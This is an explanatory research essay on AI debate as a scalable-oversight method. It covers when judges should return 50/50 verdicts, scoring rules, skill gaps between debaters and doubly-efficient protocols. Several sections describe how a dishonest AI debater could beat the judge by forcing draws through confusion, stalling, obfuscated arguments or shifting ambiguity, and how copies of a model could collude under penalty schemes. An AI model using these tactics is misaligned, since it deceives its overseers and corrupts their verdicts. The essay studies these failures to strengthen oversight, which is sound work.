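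The opposite error is just as likely on difficult questions. The test deletes a sound explanation if the judge can't check it, even if it is the only thing connecting two quotations. A fall to 50% could then mean that either rhetoric or expertise had decided the debate. Experimenters would also have to decide how to treat claims that the judge could have checked but didn't, since some AI judges check far less than others.

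Michael and colleagues' feedback form could help show how often such errors occur. After each debate, participants rated the story's evidence for each side from 1 to 5, and also rated how effectively each debater had used it. Debates in which one side had better evidence but the other used its evidence better would be good test cases. Only people who know the whole story can give these ratings, so researchers could use them to validate a test, but not to replace it where nobody knows the answer.

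### Debating whether the debate was fair

Kovařík and Carey also mention a second debate about whether a debater argued fairly. It could expose stalling, manipulation or selective evidence, but they warn that it may be harder to judge than the original question. For instance, in their example of distracting evidence, the problem has already been solved. The judge has to know that the solution exists to recognize the evidence as a distraction, and a judge who knew that would not have needed the second debate.

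If the same debaters argue about fairness, the skill gap still affects the result. Suppose the stronger debater cheated, the skill gap is 2, and the truth advantage on the fairness question is 1. The weaker debater then proves its accusation only 27% of the time, no more often than it would have won the original debate against the same liar. To succeed more than half the time, it needs a truth advantage above 2 on the fairness question.

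Some narrow accusations might qualify, such as the claim that Bob misquoted Alice, which anyone can check against the transcript. It is much harder to settle whether his emphasis was misleading. Debaters can also win by making false accusations, as Bob did in the 2026 training runs with a weakened judge.

People are also poor at noticing manipulation. In the detective-story experiment, only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used the manipulative argument. Those who did were less likely to choose that side (48%, compared with 63% of the others). But the experimenters gave the manipulative argument to the correct side as often as to the wrong one, so distrusting it would not reliably lead to the truth. Finding that one debater argued unfairly is therefore a reason to doubt the verdict, but it doesn't justify awarding the debate to the opponent.

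Kovařík and Carey also mention measuring whether a discussion improves a person's performance on an exam. Carro and colleagues tried something similar in their 2026 experiments by asking some human judges a different question on the same topic after the debate. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as those who answered the debated question, but too close to 50% to rule out guessing. An exam could reveal that a judge had learned only whom to believe. But it would need questions whose answers somebody already knows, and a skilled liar might teach the judge a false account consistent enough that the judge gets them all wrong in the same way.

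## Returning a 50/50 verdict when the evidence does not settle the question

A debater can argue much better than its opponent without proving its answer. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk from about the end of 2023, Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, explained how a judge should score such a debate. In his example, debater A is clear and cooperative and responds to all of B's points. The judge may still report 50-50, because A has not made a comprehensive case or given fully satisfactory evidence that its answer must be right.

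Bowman is content for many debates to stay unresolved as long as the judge is right about the others. He calls this a preference for precision (the share of resolved debates that the judge gets right) over recall (the share of questions that debate answers). One of his examples is asking a model for molecules that might treat a new disease, where a tentative answer that nobody has reason to trust would be of little help.

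The rule matters for unequal debaters because it changes what a judge can infer when an opponent fails to refute a claim. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, a judge may believe a claim because of that failure, but the inference is only as reliable as the opponent's ability to refute false claims. An audience member asked Bowman what would happen if one AI made a convincing but false argument and the other missed the counterargument. He replied that the judge has to verify the sources and the logic, and that a successful case would often be "pretty close to a proof". The verdict would then not depend on the opponent raising the right objections, so his answer would also cover an opponent too weak to raise them.

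Bowman still wants an opponent because he doesn't trust human reasoning enough to rely on the judge's checking alone. He describes the opponent and the demand for a complete case as partly redundant safeguards. A large gap between the debaters removes most of the protection the opponent provides, so the judge's checking becomes nearly the only safeguard.

### Earlier and fuller versions

The idea of a neutral verdict predates the talk. In 2019, Kovařík and Carey listed a judge who can ignore "suspicious or uninformative debates" among possible extensions of their model, but they did not define either word or analyse the option. Anthropic's fall 2023 debate update also allows debates to go undecided. Bowman credits Tamera Lanham, a colleague at Anthropic, with helping to write up the research agenda.

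Michael and colleagues give the fullest written version. They want judges to report probabilities so that debate can "fail gracefully" when a question is confusing or the arguments are too complex to follow. In the worst case, judges could decide a debate only when one side has given positive proof of its answer. They acknowledge that this gives up some of the power of the original method, which can settle questions whose full proof is too long to present. They hope judges can rely more on unrefuted claims as debaters improve and judges get better at estimating the debaters' skill. On this view, judges should require positive proof when they can't count on a capable opponent.

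### What the human study measured

Bowman's main evidence was an experiment by Michael and colleagues. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges between February and August 2023, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The debaters could read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, but the judge could see only the passages they quoted. Both debaters wrote opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. After each round, the judge reported a probability for each answer and either ended the debate or accepted a small penalty to continue. Judges learned the correct answer afterwards, so they could improve with practice.

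Judges in human debates were 84% accurate, 10 points above consultancy. Bowman called this result both reassuring and worrying. After months of practice, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions.

Debate also improved calibration. Michael and colleagues grouped verdicts into 10-point bands of stated confidence and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band. The average gap was 0.11 in human debates and 0.17 in human consultancies. But when judges reported at least 95% confidence in a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

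Overconfidence can leave a judge with a lower score than a 50-50 verdict would earn. Michael and colleagues scored judges using base-2 logarithms, so a judge who reported 50-50 before the first speech would score −1. Judges of human debates did better, averaging −0.89, but the averages were −1.24 for human consultancies, −1.20 for debates by GPT-4 and −1.16 for consultancies by GPT-4. In those three conditions, judges would have scored higher by declaring 50-50 at the start, even though they were right 74% to 80% of the time.

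The penalty for continuing accounts for about 0.2 points of each average. Without it, judges of human consultancies would have scored about −1.04, still slightly worse than an immediate 50-50. If they had chosen the same answers but always reported 74% confidence, they would have averaged −0.83. Their choices contained useful information, but overconfidence lowered their scores by more than that information raised them.

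The study did not test the 50/50 rule. Michael and colleagues told judges to report how likely each answer was to be the one the question writer had marked correct. Judges could take the debaters' skill into account, and nobody told them to withhold a verdict when a case was incomplete. The debaters also came from a single pool, so the study did not deliberately create a gap between them.

In its error analysis, rhetoric and style contributed to only 8% of the mistaken verdicts in human debates. In 46%, the honest debater failed to present important evidence, and in 25%, the judge ended the debate after one round. A rule aimed only at rhetoric would have prevented few of these mistakes. Bowman's broader demand for a complete case might have prevented more, because it would have given judges a reason to keep asking questions.

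### Why an honestly scored judge would report 50%

A judge who wants a good score already has a reason to stay neutral when the evidence is balanced. Let p be the true chance that an answer is correct, given everything the judge could check, and let r be the probability that the judge reports. With natural logarithms, the average loss is

−p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r),

measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The loss is smallest when r = p. Suppose that p is 50%, but one debater's skill leaves the judge 88% sure. (In the log-odds model, a skill gap of 2 has this effect when neither answer is easier to defend.) Reporting 88% costs 1.12 nats on average, compared with 0.69 for reporting 50%.

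The same score also penalizes unnecessary neutrality. If the evidence supports an answer at 95%, reporting 50% gives an expected loss of 0.69 nats instead of 0.20. That increase of 0.49 nats is slightly larger than the persuaded judge's increase of 0.43.

Honest scoring doesn't always recommend 50/50 when a case is incomplete. Suppose a judge can't tell whether a debate was won on evidence, which would make the winner 95% likely to be right, or on rhetoric, which would make it 50%. If both explanations are equally likely, the honest report is 72.5%. Bowman's rule would still give 50%, because neither debater has made a full case. The rule gives up some information so that people can trust the verdicts that favor one side.

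How much information a 50/50 verdict loses depends on the gap in strength between the debaters. The table uses the log-odds model with a truth advantage of 1, and a coin toss assigns the sides. The judge knows which debater is stronger and sees that debater win, but can't check the arguments.

| Debater gap | Chance that the winner's answer is correct | Extra loss from reporting 50% |
|---|---|---|
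| 0 (either debater wins) | 73% | 0.11 nats |
| 1 | 64% | 0.04 nats |
| 2 | 57% | 0.01 nats |
| 3 | 53% | under 0.01 nats |

When the debaters are equal, winning is itself evidence, and a neutral verdict discards it. When the gap is 2 or more, a win by the stronger debater is such weak evidence about the answer that reporting 50% adds almost nothing to the judge's expected log loss. But when the weaker debater wins at a gap of 2, its answer is correct 85% of the time, and a neutral verdict would add 0.27 nats. A judge who knew the gap would therefore return a neutral verdict mainly when the stronger debater wins without proving its case.

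### When the fallback should not be 50%

If a debate contains no usable evidence, the judge should end with the same belief as before. This prior need not be 50%. In Kovařík and Carey's model of independent evidence, irrelevant statements leave the judge at the prior.

Their ten-part conjunction, where the judge starts at 1 in 1,024, shows how misleading an automatic 50% could be. A judge who moved to 50% after hearing only irrelevant statements would be treating them as 6.9 units of evidence for the conjunction.

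In many experiments, the judge's prior is close to 50% because one of two answers is correct, chance decides which debater defends it, and the judge knows nothing about the source text. Michael and colleagues' judges began between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Outside the laboratory, a judge may know much more. If an answer has a 90% chance of being correct based on past experience and the debate adds nothing, reporting 50% instead of 90% raises the judge's average log loss by 0.37 nats.

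Returning to the prior helps only if the prior is reasonably accurate. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 was less accurate after the debates than before, so it would have done better by ignoring them, and much worse by choosing at random. The human judges were right less than half the time before the debate, as about half of them began with a false belief about the topic, so returning to their priors would have been less accurate than tossing a coin.

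The prior can also distort the debaters' rewards. If each debater's reward depends on the judge's final probability, a debater defending an answer with a 90% prior earns a large reward even if the judge learns nothing from the debate. Designers could avoid this by rewarding debaters only for changes in the judge's probability from the prior.

Kovařík and Carey's model also gives one way to decide whether a question is still open. Suppose that the answer depends on K independent pieces of evidence and each debater has revealed N of them, strongest first. If neither debater's last piece was worth more than s units, the remaining evidence can move the judge's log-odds by at most

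s(K − 2N).

With K = 12, N = 4 and s = 0.5, the remaining evidence can shift the judge's natural log-odds by at most 2. A judge who is 82% confident in an answer could still fall to 38%, so the question is open. If the judge is 95% confident, the same shift would leave them at 72%, so the remaining evidence can't change which answer is more likely.

This calculation depends on both debaters presenting their best evidence first. If a weak debater overlooked its best argument, the true answer could lie outside the limit, and the judge would treat the question as settled because one side had argued badly. Few questions have a known number of independent facts, so the formula is more useful as a guide than as a test. The judge should ask what evidence is missing and how much it could matter.

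### What neutral verdicts cost in coverage

A judge can make fewer mistakes by returning neutral verdicts more often, so accuracy is hard to interpret without coverage, the share of debates in which the verdict is not neutral. Suppose evidence settles 60 of 100 debates, and the judge is right in 95% of them. Rhetoric decides the other 40, and the judge is right in 55% of those. The judge gets 57 + 22 = 79 debates right. If the judge could identify the 40 rhetorical debates and stay neutral in all of them, accuracy would rise from 79% to 95% and coverage would fall from 100% to 60%.

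No test is likely to separate sound debates from rhetorical ones so cleanly. If a test wrongly flags 12 of the 60 sound debates and misses 10 of the 40 rhetorical ones, 58 verdicts remain. About 51 of these are correct, assuming the 12 sound debates were no harder than the other 48, so accuracy is 88% and coverage is 58%. Flagging 42 debates at random would give the same coverage but leave accuracy at 79%.

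| Policy | Right | Wrong | Neutral | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always decide | 79 | 21 | 0 | 79% |
| Neutral with a perfect test | 57 | 3 | 40 | 95% |
| Neutral with the imperfect test | 51 | 7 | 42 | 88% |

The imperfect test prevents about 14 wrong verdicts and loses 28 correct ones. If a neutral verdict does neither good nor harm, using this test helps overall only when a wrong verdict does at least about twice as much harm as a correct one does good. With the perfect test, about 1.2 times as much harm is enough. A person using debate to check whether an AI system is safe may well accept losing correct verdicts to avoid wrong ones, but someone choosing between two restaurants probably would not.

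The result also depends on how people count neutral verdicts. If each one counts as half right, like a coin toss, the perfect test reduces the total from 79 to 77. Kovařík and Carey's error measure works this way. When the debaters can't reveal enough to resolve an exclusive-or, both do best by answering ½ although the truth is 0 or 1, which counts as an error of one half. The logarithmic score can favor neutral verdicts because it penalizes false confidence, which a count of right answers doesn't measure. If the judge would otherwise have reported 88% confidence in the 40 rhetorical debates and 95% in the rest, staying neutral in the rhetorical debates lowers the average loss from 0.53 to 0.40 nats.

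A debater gap can make the rule more or less valuable. At a gap of 2 and a truth advantage of 1, if the stronger debater is dishonest in all 40 rhetorical debates, the judge gets only 27% of them right, and overall accuracy without the rule falls to 68%. If the stronger debater is honest in all 40, the judge gets 95% of them right, and neutral verdicts discard 38 correct answers without improving accuracy. The judge doesn't know which situation applies, so using the rule protects against errors in the first but loses correct answers in the second.

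In Michael and colleagues' study, human judges were right in 88% of the verdicts they gave with at least 95% confidence. Bowman's study, also with human judges, found confident mistakes in 6% to 7% of debates. If it used the same threshold, the two figures together suggest that judges were that confident in roughly 50% to 58% of debates. Keeping only those verdicts would have raised accuracy from 84% to 88% but left nearly half of the debates undecided.

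Carro and colleagues' human judges gained more from filtering, but they started from a lower accuracy. They had made most of the gain by a confidence threshold of 75 out of 100, where accuracy was 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85 added only one more percentage point and left little more than a quarter of the verdicts, a quarter of which were still wrong.

A judge's confidence is also a poor substitute for checking the case, because a persuasive debater can raise it. Carro and colleagues report that consultancy made human judges more confident without making them more accurate, and a confidence threshold would let those verdicts through. In both studies the experimenters filtered the verdicts afterwards. No published experiment appears to have told judges to use the 50/50 rule with deliberately unequal debaters.

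The 50/50 rule may also leave the most important questions unanswered. Bowman says that debate can't settle a question if the simplest argument for the correct answer is too complex for any human judge. A judge who follows the rule would avoid a confident mistake on such a question but would never answer it, however good the debaters were. Bowman adds that safety researchers would need another method if such questions turned out to be central.

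### Whether AI judges stay neutral

Most large-scale debate training would use AI judges, and the evidence that they stay neutral when they should is weak. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* with the No-Consensus benchmark, which has about 900 questions on which people disagree, each with two plausible answers. Some questions concern taste or morality, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. Others are unresolved scientific questions, such as whether parallel universes exist.

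The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, two Llama 3.1 models and Mistral 7B. They first asked each model for its own answer and let it say that the question was debatable. Then two copies of the model debated for three rounds, and a third copy chose a winner or declared a tie. On controversial questions, all five models were less neutral as debate judges than when answering directly. The drop ranged from 35 percentage points for the smaller Llama model to 75 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On unsolved scientific questions, the drop ranged from 28 to 85 points. But both Llama models became more neutral on ambiguous questions about language.

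Radharapu and colleagues then varied which models debated and which model judged. Averaged over the benchmark, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates, whichever model supplied the arguments. GPT-4o did so in 33% to 40%, and the smaller Llama model in 62% to 65%. The tie rate therefore depended far more on the judge than on the debaters. This is discouraging for the 50/50 rule, which works only if a judge's neutrality depends on what the debaters show.

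The benchmark can't measure how well a judge applies the rule, though, because every question in it is contested. A judge that always declared a tie would look perfectly neutral. A better test would mix settled and unsettled questions, and count both ties on the settled ones and picking a side on the unsettled ones as mistakes. People also disagree about some questions that have good answers, so disagreement doesn't show that evidence is lacking. Radharapu and colleagues accept that a model should sometimes take a side on a contested question.

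Even a judge that returns a tie may not be following Bowman's rule. When models scored the two answers separately, they often gave equal scores because both were well written, whereas Bowman's judge has to withhold a verdict when one side is plainly better but has not proved its answer. Radharapu and colleagues found in early trials that GPT-4o often picked one of the two answers unless the prompt offered a neutral option, so designers need to at least offer one.

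An instruction to decide can push a judge away from 50/50. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge on 100 questions about stories. The judge could end the debate after any round or let it continue for up to five rounds. In ordinary debates it usually assigned probabilities close to 50% and almost always chose to continue. Its probabilities moved away from 50% only in the fifth round, when the prompt reminded it that this was the last chance to decide. The debaters also spoke again in that round, so the reminder may not explain the whole change. But a judge following the 50/50 rule should not become more certain because time has run out.

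Newer models don't clearly solve the problem. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were outvoted after the debate reported an average confidence of 81.5 if they had started with a true general belief and 78.7 if they had started with a false one. A difference of less than three points would be little help in deciding which verdicts to withhold. But the experimenters had instructed the models to hold these beliefs, so the models' confidence in their own beliefs might be more informative.

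Some evidence suggests that AI judges can withhold a verdict. In the fact-checking experiment that supplied only evidence about other claims, the smaller judge declined to decide on 257 of 300 claims. But that judge had an explicit option for insufficient evidence, and no skilled debater was trying to persuade it. Arnesen and colleagues addressed GPT-4-Turbo's overconfidence by training it further on human verdicts. This might also help, but the trained judge would copy any overconfidence in those verdicts.

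### A 50% report, abstention, discarding and referral

A judge or designer who doesn't want to pick a side has four options, and they have different consequences:

- A 50% report is a claim that both answers are equally likely. It receives a score like any other probability.
- An abstention makes no claim about the probabilities.
- Discarding the debate removes it from the record, and the judge returns to the prior.
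- Referral passes the question to a person, who may gather new evidence.

A judge that can abstain needs a score for abstaining. Under the logarithmic rule, every uncertain report has a negative expected score, so a judge that scored zero for abstaining would abstain whenever it had any doubt. In base-2 logarithms, a score of −1 makes abstaining exactly equivalent to reporting 50%, while a score of about −0.47 makes answering worthwhile only when the judge is more than 90% sure. Designers can therefore choose how cautious the judge should be, but an overconfident judge will still answer too often.

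Discarding a debate makes sense when something went wrong with the debate itself, such as the judge relying on an invented quotation. But if designers discard every hard debate, the remaining record will make debate look more accurate than it is, and debaters in training will receive no reward or penalty for what they did in the discarded debates. If the judge reports 50% instead, the debate stays in the record and, under Kovařík and Carey's scoring for yes-or-no questions, both sides get zero.

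Referral is the only one of the four that can lead to a better answer. In the example with the imperfect test, suppose a person reviews the 42 neutral debates and is right about 80% of them. Together with the judge's 51 correct verdicts, that makes about 85 correct answers out of 100, compared with 79 when the judge always decides. But debate is meant for questions that people can't answer alone. If the reviewer is right only half the time, the total is 72, which is worse than letting the judge decide.

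## How debaters could exploit a neutral verdict

A neutral verdict limits what a persuasive liar can win, but it also gives a losing debater a better result than losing. The objection to the 50/50 rule has three premises:

1. Each debater's reward is the judge's final probability for its answer.
2. A debater that expects less than 50% therefore gains from a neutral verdict.
3. Such a debater can sometimes cause a neutral verdict by confusing the debate.

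If all three hold, training will reinforce confusing arguments whenever a debater is behind.

### What confusion pays

Suppose a debater expects 20% if it argues normally. It tries to wreck the debate instead, succeeds with probability d, and still expects 20% if it fails. Its expected reward is

(1 − d) × 20% + d × 50% = 20% + 30%d.

The two rewards add up to 100%, so the opponent loses the same amount. With d = 0.5, the losing debater expects 35% instead of 20%, and its opponent expects 65% instead of 80%. If the opponent is honest, the advantage of defending the correct answer shrinks from 60 points to 30, and at d = 1 it disappears.

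A failed attempt may also hurt the debater. If the judge notices it and finishes at 10% instead of 20%, wrecking the debate helps the debater only when d is above 25%.

The scoring rule also affects how much a debater gains from a neutral verdict. Under the logarithmic reward that Michael and colleagues used, moving a judge from 20% to 50% confidence in the losing debater's answer would raise that debater's reward by 1.32 points and lower its opponent's by only 0.68.

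The debater gap determines which side has a motive to confuse the judge into a neutral verdict. In the log-odds model with a truth advantage of 1 and a gap of 2, a liar who is the weaker debater expects a score of 5% and could gain up to 45 points from a neutral verdict. A liar who is the stronger debater expects 73% and has no reason to confuse the judge. The honest opponent, who expects 27%, does have a reason, but a neutral verdict is an improvement in that case because the judge would otherwise probably choose the wrong answer. The incentive therefore does the most harm in debates that the judge would usually have decided correctly.

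Kovařík and Carey expect a losing debater to gamble by complicating the debate. This debater has a different motive, because it wants a less predictable verdict. Suppose the judge names whichever side is ahead, and the losing debater's final log-odds are normally distributed with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. It wins about 2% of the time. If complications double the standard deviation, it wins about 16% of the time. If each debater's reward is instead the probability the judge assigns to its side, variance alone doesn't help, since an even chance of 10% or 30% gives the same expected reward as a certain 20%. But the 50/50 rule gives the debater a new reason to complicate the debate, because confusion now moves its expected reward towards 50%.

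### Whether debaters can force a draw

The third premise is an empirical claim, and the best evidence for it comes from debates between people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated tricky physics problems. It lists "forcing a draw" by delay or confusion as a possible dishonest strategy.

Dishonest debaters were already using tactics that could confuse a judge. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, to gain time, and asked a question of its own to take control of the discussion. Even intelligent, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not decide reliably. These judges were not following the 50/50 rule, so although the experiments show that confusion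 was easy to create, they don't show how often it would have led to a neutral verdict.

A debater can also use an obfuscated argument, one that neither side fully understands. Barnes once played both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she argued from the Bernoulli principle that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water would go farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the flaw. The rules at the time told judges to treat an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. A neutral verdict would have given the liar a draw instead of a win, which improves on that rule but still rewards the liar more than a correct verdict would.

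The only training result that bears directly on the question is discouraging but hard to interpret. Kenton and colleagues (2026) tried some preliminary debate runs on mathematics problems with draws allowed. These runs, and others with a critic that did not learn, did no better than training the solver alone, and some did worse. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver, which explains the poor results with a fixed critic better than those with draws. They do not report whether the debaters learned to force draws.

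### A debate that stays at one half

A debater may not need to confuse the judge to get a neutral verdict. In feature debate, where the debaters take turns revealing true facts, Kovařík and Carey construct a question on which either side can keep the judge's belief at 50%.

Suppose a judge must decide whether an odd number of five features equal 1. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each of the two debaters has four turns. Their eight turns are enough to reveal all five features, but if one debater uses its turns on irrelevant features, the other can reveal only four of the five. The missing feature is as likely to make the total odd as even, so the judge assigns each answer a 50% probability throughout the debate, even though it reasons perfectly and neither debater says anything false.

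If one debater defends yes and the other defends no, both score zero. Revealing all five features would have given the liar −1, so it gains one point by avoiding the subject.

When debaters may answer with any number from 0 to 1, both do best to answer ½ unless one of them can reveal all the relevant features without help. Suppose the true answer is 1, and one debater says 1 while the other says ½. The judge finishes at ½, which matches the second debater's answer, so that debater scores ½ and the truthful one scores −½.

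A fifth turn would let an honest debater do this, provided it can find all five features. If it finds each one 90% of the time, it finds all five in only 59% of debates. In the other 41%, the judge stays at 50% even though the liar has shown no skill.

Few real questions have this structure. On most, partial evidence moves a sensible judge partway toward an answer. Under Bowman's rule, however, the judge reports 50% until one side has made a complete case. A liar then only has to stop its opponent from proving one necessary step, much as it only has to keep one feature hidden here.

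### Changing the rewards

Designers could try to reduce the reward for creating confusion. The table shows the reward a debater would get under several rules if it expected a 20% chance of winning and succeeded in wrecking the debate.

| Rule for a wrecked debate | Debater that wrecked it | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral verdict | 50% | 50% |
| Neutral verdict, with a 30-point penalty for both | 20% | 20% |
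| The side the judge blames loses, and the judge is right | 0% | 100% |
| The side the judge blames loses, and the judge is wrong | 100% | 0% |
| Burden of proof on the debater that wrecked it | 0% | 100% |
| Burden of proof on its opponent | 100% | 0% |

A penalty of 30 points for both debaters leaves this debater with nothing to gain from a neutral verdict. A debater that expected only 5% would need a penalty of 45 points. But the 30-point penalty also drops the opponent from 80% to 20%, despite it doing nothing wrong. An honest debater that cannot fully prove its case would also have a reason to exaggerate, since it now loses points by admitting that the question is open.

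The larger problem is that the game is no longer zero-sum. With the 30-point penalty, the debaters share 100% after a decisive verdict and only 40% after a neutral one. If both know that a question would otherwise end in a neutral verdict, they can choose at random which of them gives in. Each then expects 50% instead of 20%, and the judge reaches a confident verdict that has nothing to do with the truth. Kovařík and Carey warn that a negative reward for inconclusive debates could encourage such collusion ("I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me"). Copies of one model might collude especially easily because each can predict what the other will do.

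*AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020) argues more generally that debate depends on zero-sum rewards and that seemingly helpful changes could break it. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* originally favoured non-zero-sum scoring to stop a dishonest player from arguing forever, but its author conceded after a discussion with a reader that this was a weak argument. If a liar can always find another convincing reply, a human judge cannot tell an honest outcome from a dishonest one, and changing the scores does not help. No experiment seems to have tested whether penalties for neutral verdicts make debaters collude.

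### Blaming one debater or discarding the debate

Penalising only the debater who caused the confusion keeps the game zero-sum, but the judge must identify that debater. If the blamed side gets none of the reward, a debater that expected 20% of it gains from causing confusion whenever the judge blames the wrong side more than 20% of the time. To deter that debater, the judge must identify the culprit correctly at least 80% of the time. Participants in the detective-story experiment fell far short of that when trying to identify the manipulative side.

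A dishonest debater can use ambiguity to avoid refutation. In another example from Barnes and colleagues, air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub. The dishonest debater says that the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't imply a spill. If it includes the air, an increase in displacement would imply a spill, but displacement doesn't increase. The debater switches to whichever meaning avoids the latest objection. The judge cannot simply rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because an honest debater with 250 characters to explain an unfamiliar concept will be ambiguous too.

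Discarding the debate avoids having to assign blame, but it still lets the losing debater escape a loss. If a system in training earns an average reward of 50%, a reward of 20% makes it less likely to repeat what it just did, while a discarded debate has no effect. The debater that was winning also misses the reinforcement it would have received.

Replacing the discarded debate with a new one works better, though not perfectly. Suppose half of a debater's debates go fairly well and earn it 40%, and the other half go badly and earn nothing, for an average of 20%. It tries to wreck only the bad ones and succeeds half the time. With neutral verdicts, it would average 32.5%. If each wrecked debate leads to a rerun, its average V satisfies

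V = 0.5 × 40% + 0.25 × 0% + 0.25 × V,

which gives about 27%. The debater still gains because it can choose which debates to repeat, and the designer has to pay for a third more debates.

### Putting the burden of proof on one side

A burden of proof determines which side loses when a claim is left unproved. That side isn't rewarded for creating confusion, because it can't prove its answer with an argument that nobody can follow.

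The judge's instructions in the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues include such a rule. Alice, who solves the problem, may use standard facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree without proving them. If she cites a more advanced theorem, a paper or a competition solution, she must prove the result in full, or the judge must mark her solution incorrect. The judge decides what counts as advanced. The instructions warn that Alice may cite results that do not exist, and the rule prevents her from gaining by citing a theorem the judge cannot check.

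The rule also makes the judge more likely to reject correct answers. Elsewhere the instructions tell the judge to decide by whether Alice's final answer is correct, but a correct answer that relies on a real advanced theorem still loses if she leaves out the proof. If 100 debates end in confusion and Alice is right in 60 of them, ruling against her every time rejects all 60 correct answers, though it accepts no wrong ones.

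Bob, who criticises her solution, has the opposite incentive. If he expects a 20% chance of winning and every confused debate counts against Alice, deliberately confusing the debate gives him 20% + 80%d. With d = 0.5 that is 60%, compared with 35% under a neutral verdict. In one version of his instructions, if Bob could find no error, he was to point the judge to the part that most needed checking rather than suggest that the solution was correct, because he might have missed something. This is sensible advice for an honest critic, but a dishonest critic would do the same thing to create doubt about a sound proof.

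Requiring each debater to prove its own claims treats the two sides equally. But the judge still needs a rule for when neither proves its answer, and an even-handed rule would again produce a neutral verdict.

### What happens after a neutral verdict

Irving and colleagues designed debate for "a question or proposed action", and a neutral verdict has different consequences for each. If the question is whether a historical document is genuine, people can leave it open and look for more evidence, so the harm is mostly delay. If the question is whether to approve an action, the action either goes ahead or it doesn't, so somebody has to decide how to treat a verdict of 50%.

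Treating 50% as a refusal is not always the cautious choice. If a good action brings a benefit B and a bad one does harm C, approval is worthwhile when the probability that the action is good exceeds

C / (B + C).

When the possible harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%, and a neutral verdict should block the action. For an urgent security update, the benefit might be nine times the possible harm, so the threshold would be 10% and a neutral verdict should allow the update.

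The wording of a question can hide this choice. Suppose engineers suspect a fault in a chemical plant, and an unresolved debate always means the proposal fails. An unresolved debate then keeps the plant running if the proposal is to shut it down, but shuts it down if the proposal is to keep it running. A debater who prefers one of these outcomes may only need to keep the debate unresolved, even if the official score is a draw.

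Bowman's approach in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* is to rely on an answer only when a person fully understands why it is correct. When the decision is whether to approve a risky action, an unresolved debate changes nothing, so a debater can't get a harmful action approved by confusing the judge. But a debater can still block a useful action that way. If approval requires 90% confidence, the debater doesn't even need a neutral verdict, because lowering the judge's confidence from 95% to 85% is enough.

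## Other ways to limit the stronger debater's advantage

A neutral verdict or a burden of proof takes effect at the end of a debate, but designers can also step in earlier. They can give the honest debater an easier task, limit how hard both sides search for winning moves, change the judges, or have the two systems work through their disagreement together. These four measures are meant to make a stronger debater's extra strength less useful, whereas self-play is meant to remove the gap between debaters and side-swap averaging is meant to cancel it afterwards.

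### Giving the honest debater less to do

The liar with the 100-step bridge calculation wins because hiding an error takes much less work than finding it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, describes a form of debate that limits how much work the honest debater must do. In a doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs little more computing power than solving the problem correctly would take, and the judge needs far less than that. The dishonest debater may use unlimited computing power.

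The simplest protocol starts from a procedure that would settle the question if someone carried it out in full, with human judgments where needed. Alice writes out every step. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice has been honest, there is no wrong step for Bob to find, however long he searches. If she has lied, an honest Bob can carry out the procedure himself and point to the first step where her record differs from his. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the procedure.

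This version also uses cross-examination, in which the participants can question separate copies of a debater, which cannot communicate with each other. With a language model, this only requires deleting the earlier messages before asking each question. A lying debater has to give consistent answers across copies. Without cross-examination, Alice can state where the procedure stands at its midpoint and let Bob choose which half to dispute, much as in the prime-counting debate. The Bob who could not count primes would still lose in either version.

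Human judgments vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version that uses probabilities. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, following a plan that excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. She leaves out one study and estimates a 75% probability that a person would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters examine that study. Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%, and Bob wins otherwise.

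In this version the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate 101 times independently and taking the majority result would raise that to about 98%.

Small errors in Alice's probabilities could still add up over a long procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume a limit, K, on how sensitive the result is to human answers. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result must shift by less than K points. The number of human judgments grows with K², so the method saves work only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps. A 100-step argument that fails if any step fails has a K of about 100, so checking it this way would take more human judgments than judging every step directly.

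The constants are also very large. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of human judgment to settle one objection, because the judge must detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's probability. These numbers come from a proof, and a practical version would have to tolerate much larger errors.

### Gaps that the guarantee does not cover

Doubly-efficient debate helps less when the debaters differ in something other than computing power. Both debaters must be able to predict human judgments very accurately, so one that understands people less well could object to the wrong step. Both also receive the same question and input, so the theorems don't apply when only one of them has seen a crucial document. The argument must also be one that people could check if they read all of it.

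Once the trained system is in use, people no longer judge the debates, and the system's answer stands unless Bob objects. This creates another problem, because if Bob has become too weak to notice a flaw, a wrong answer stands without human review.

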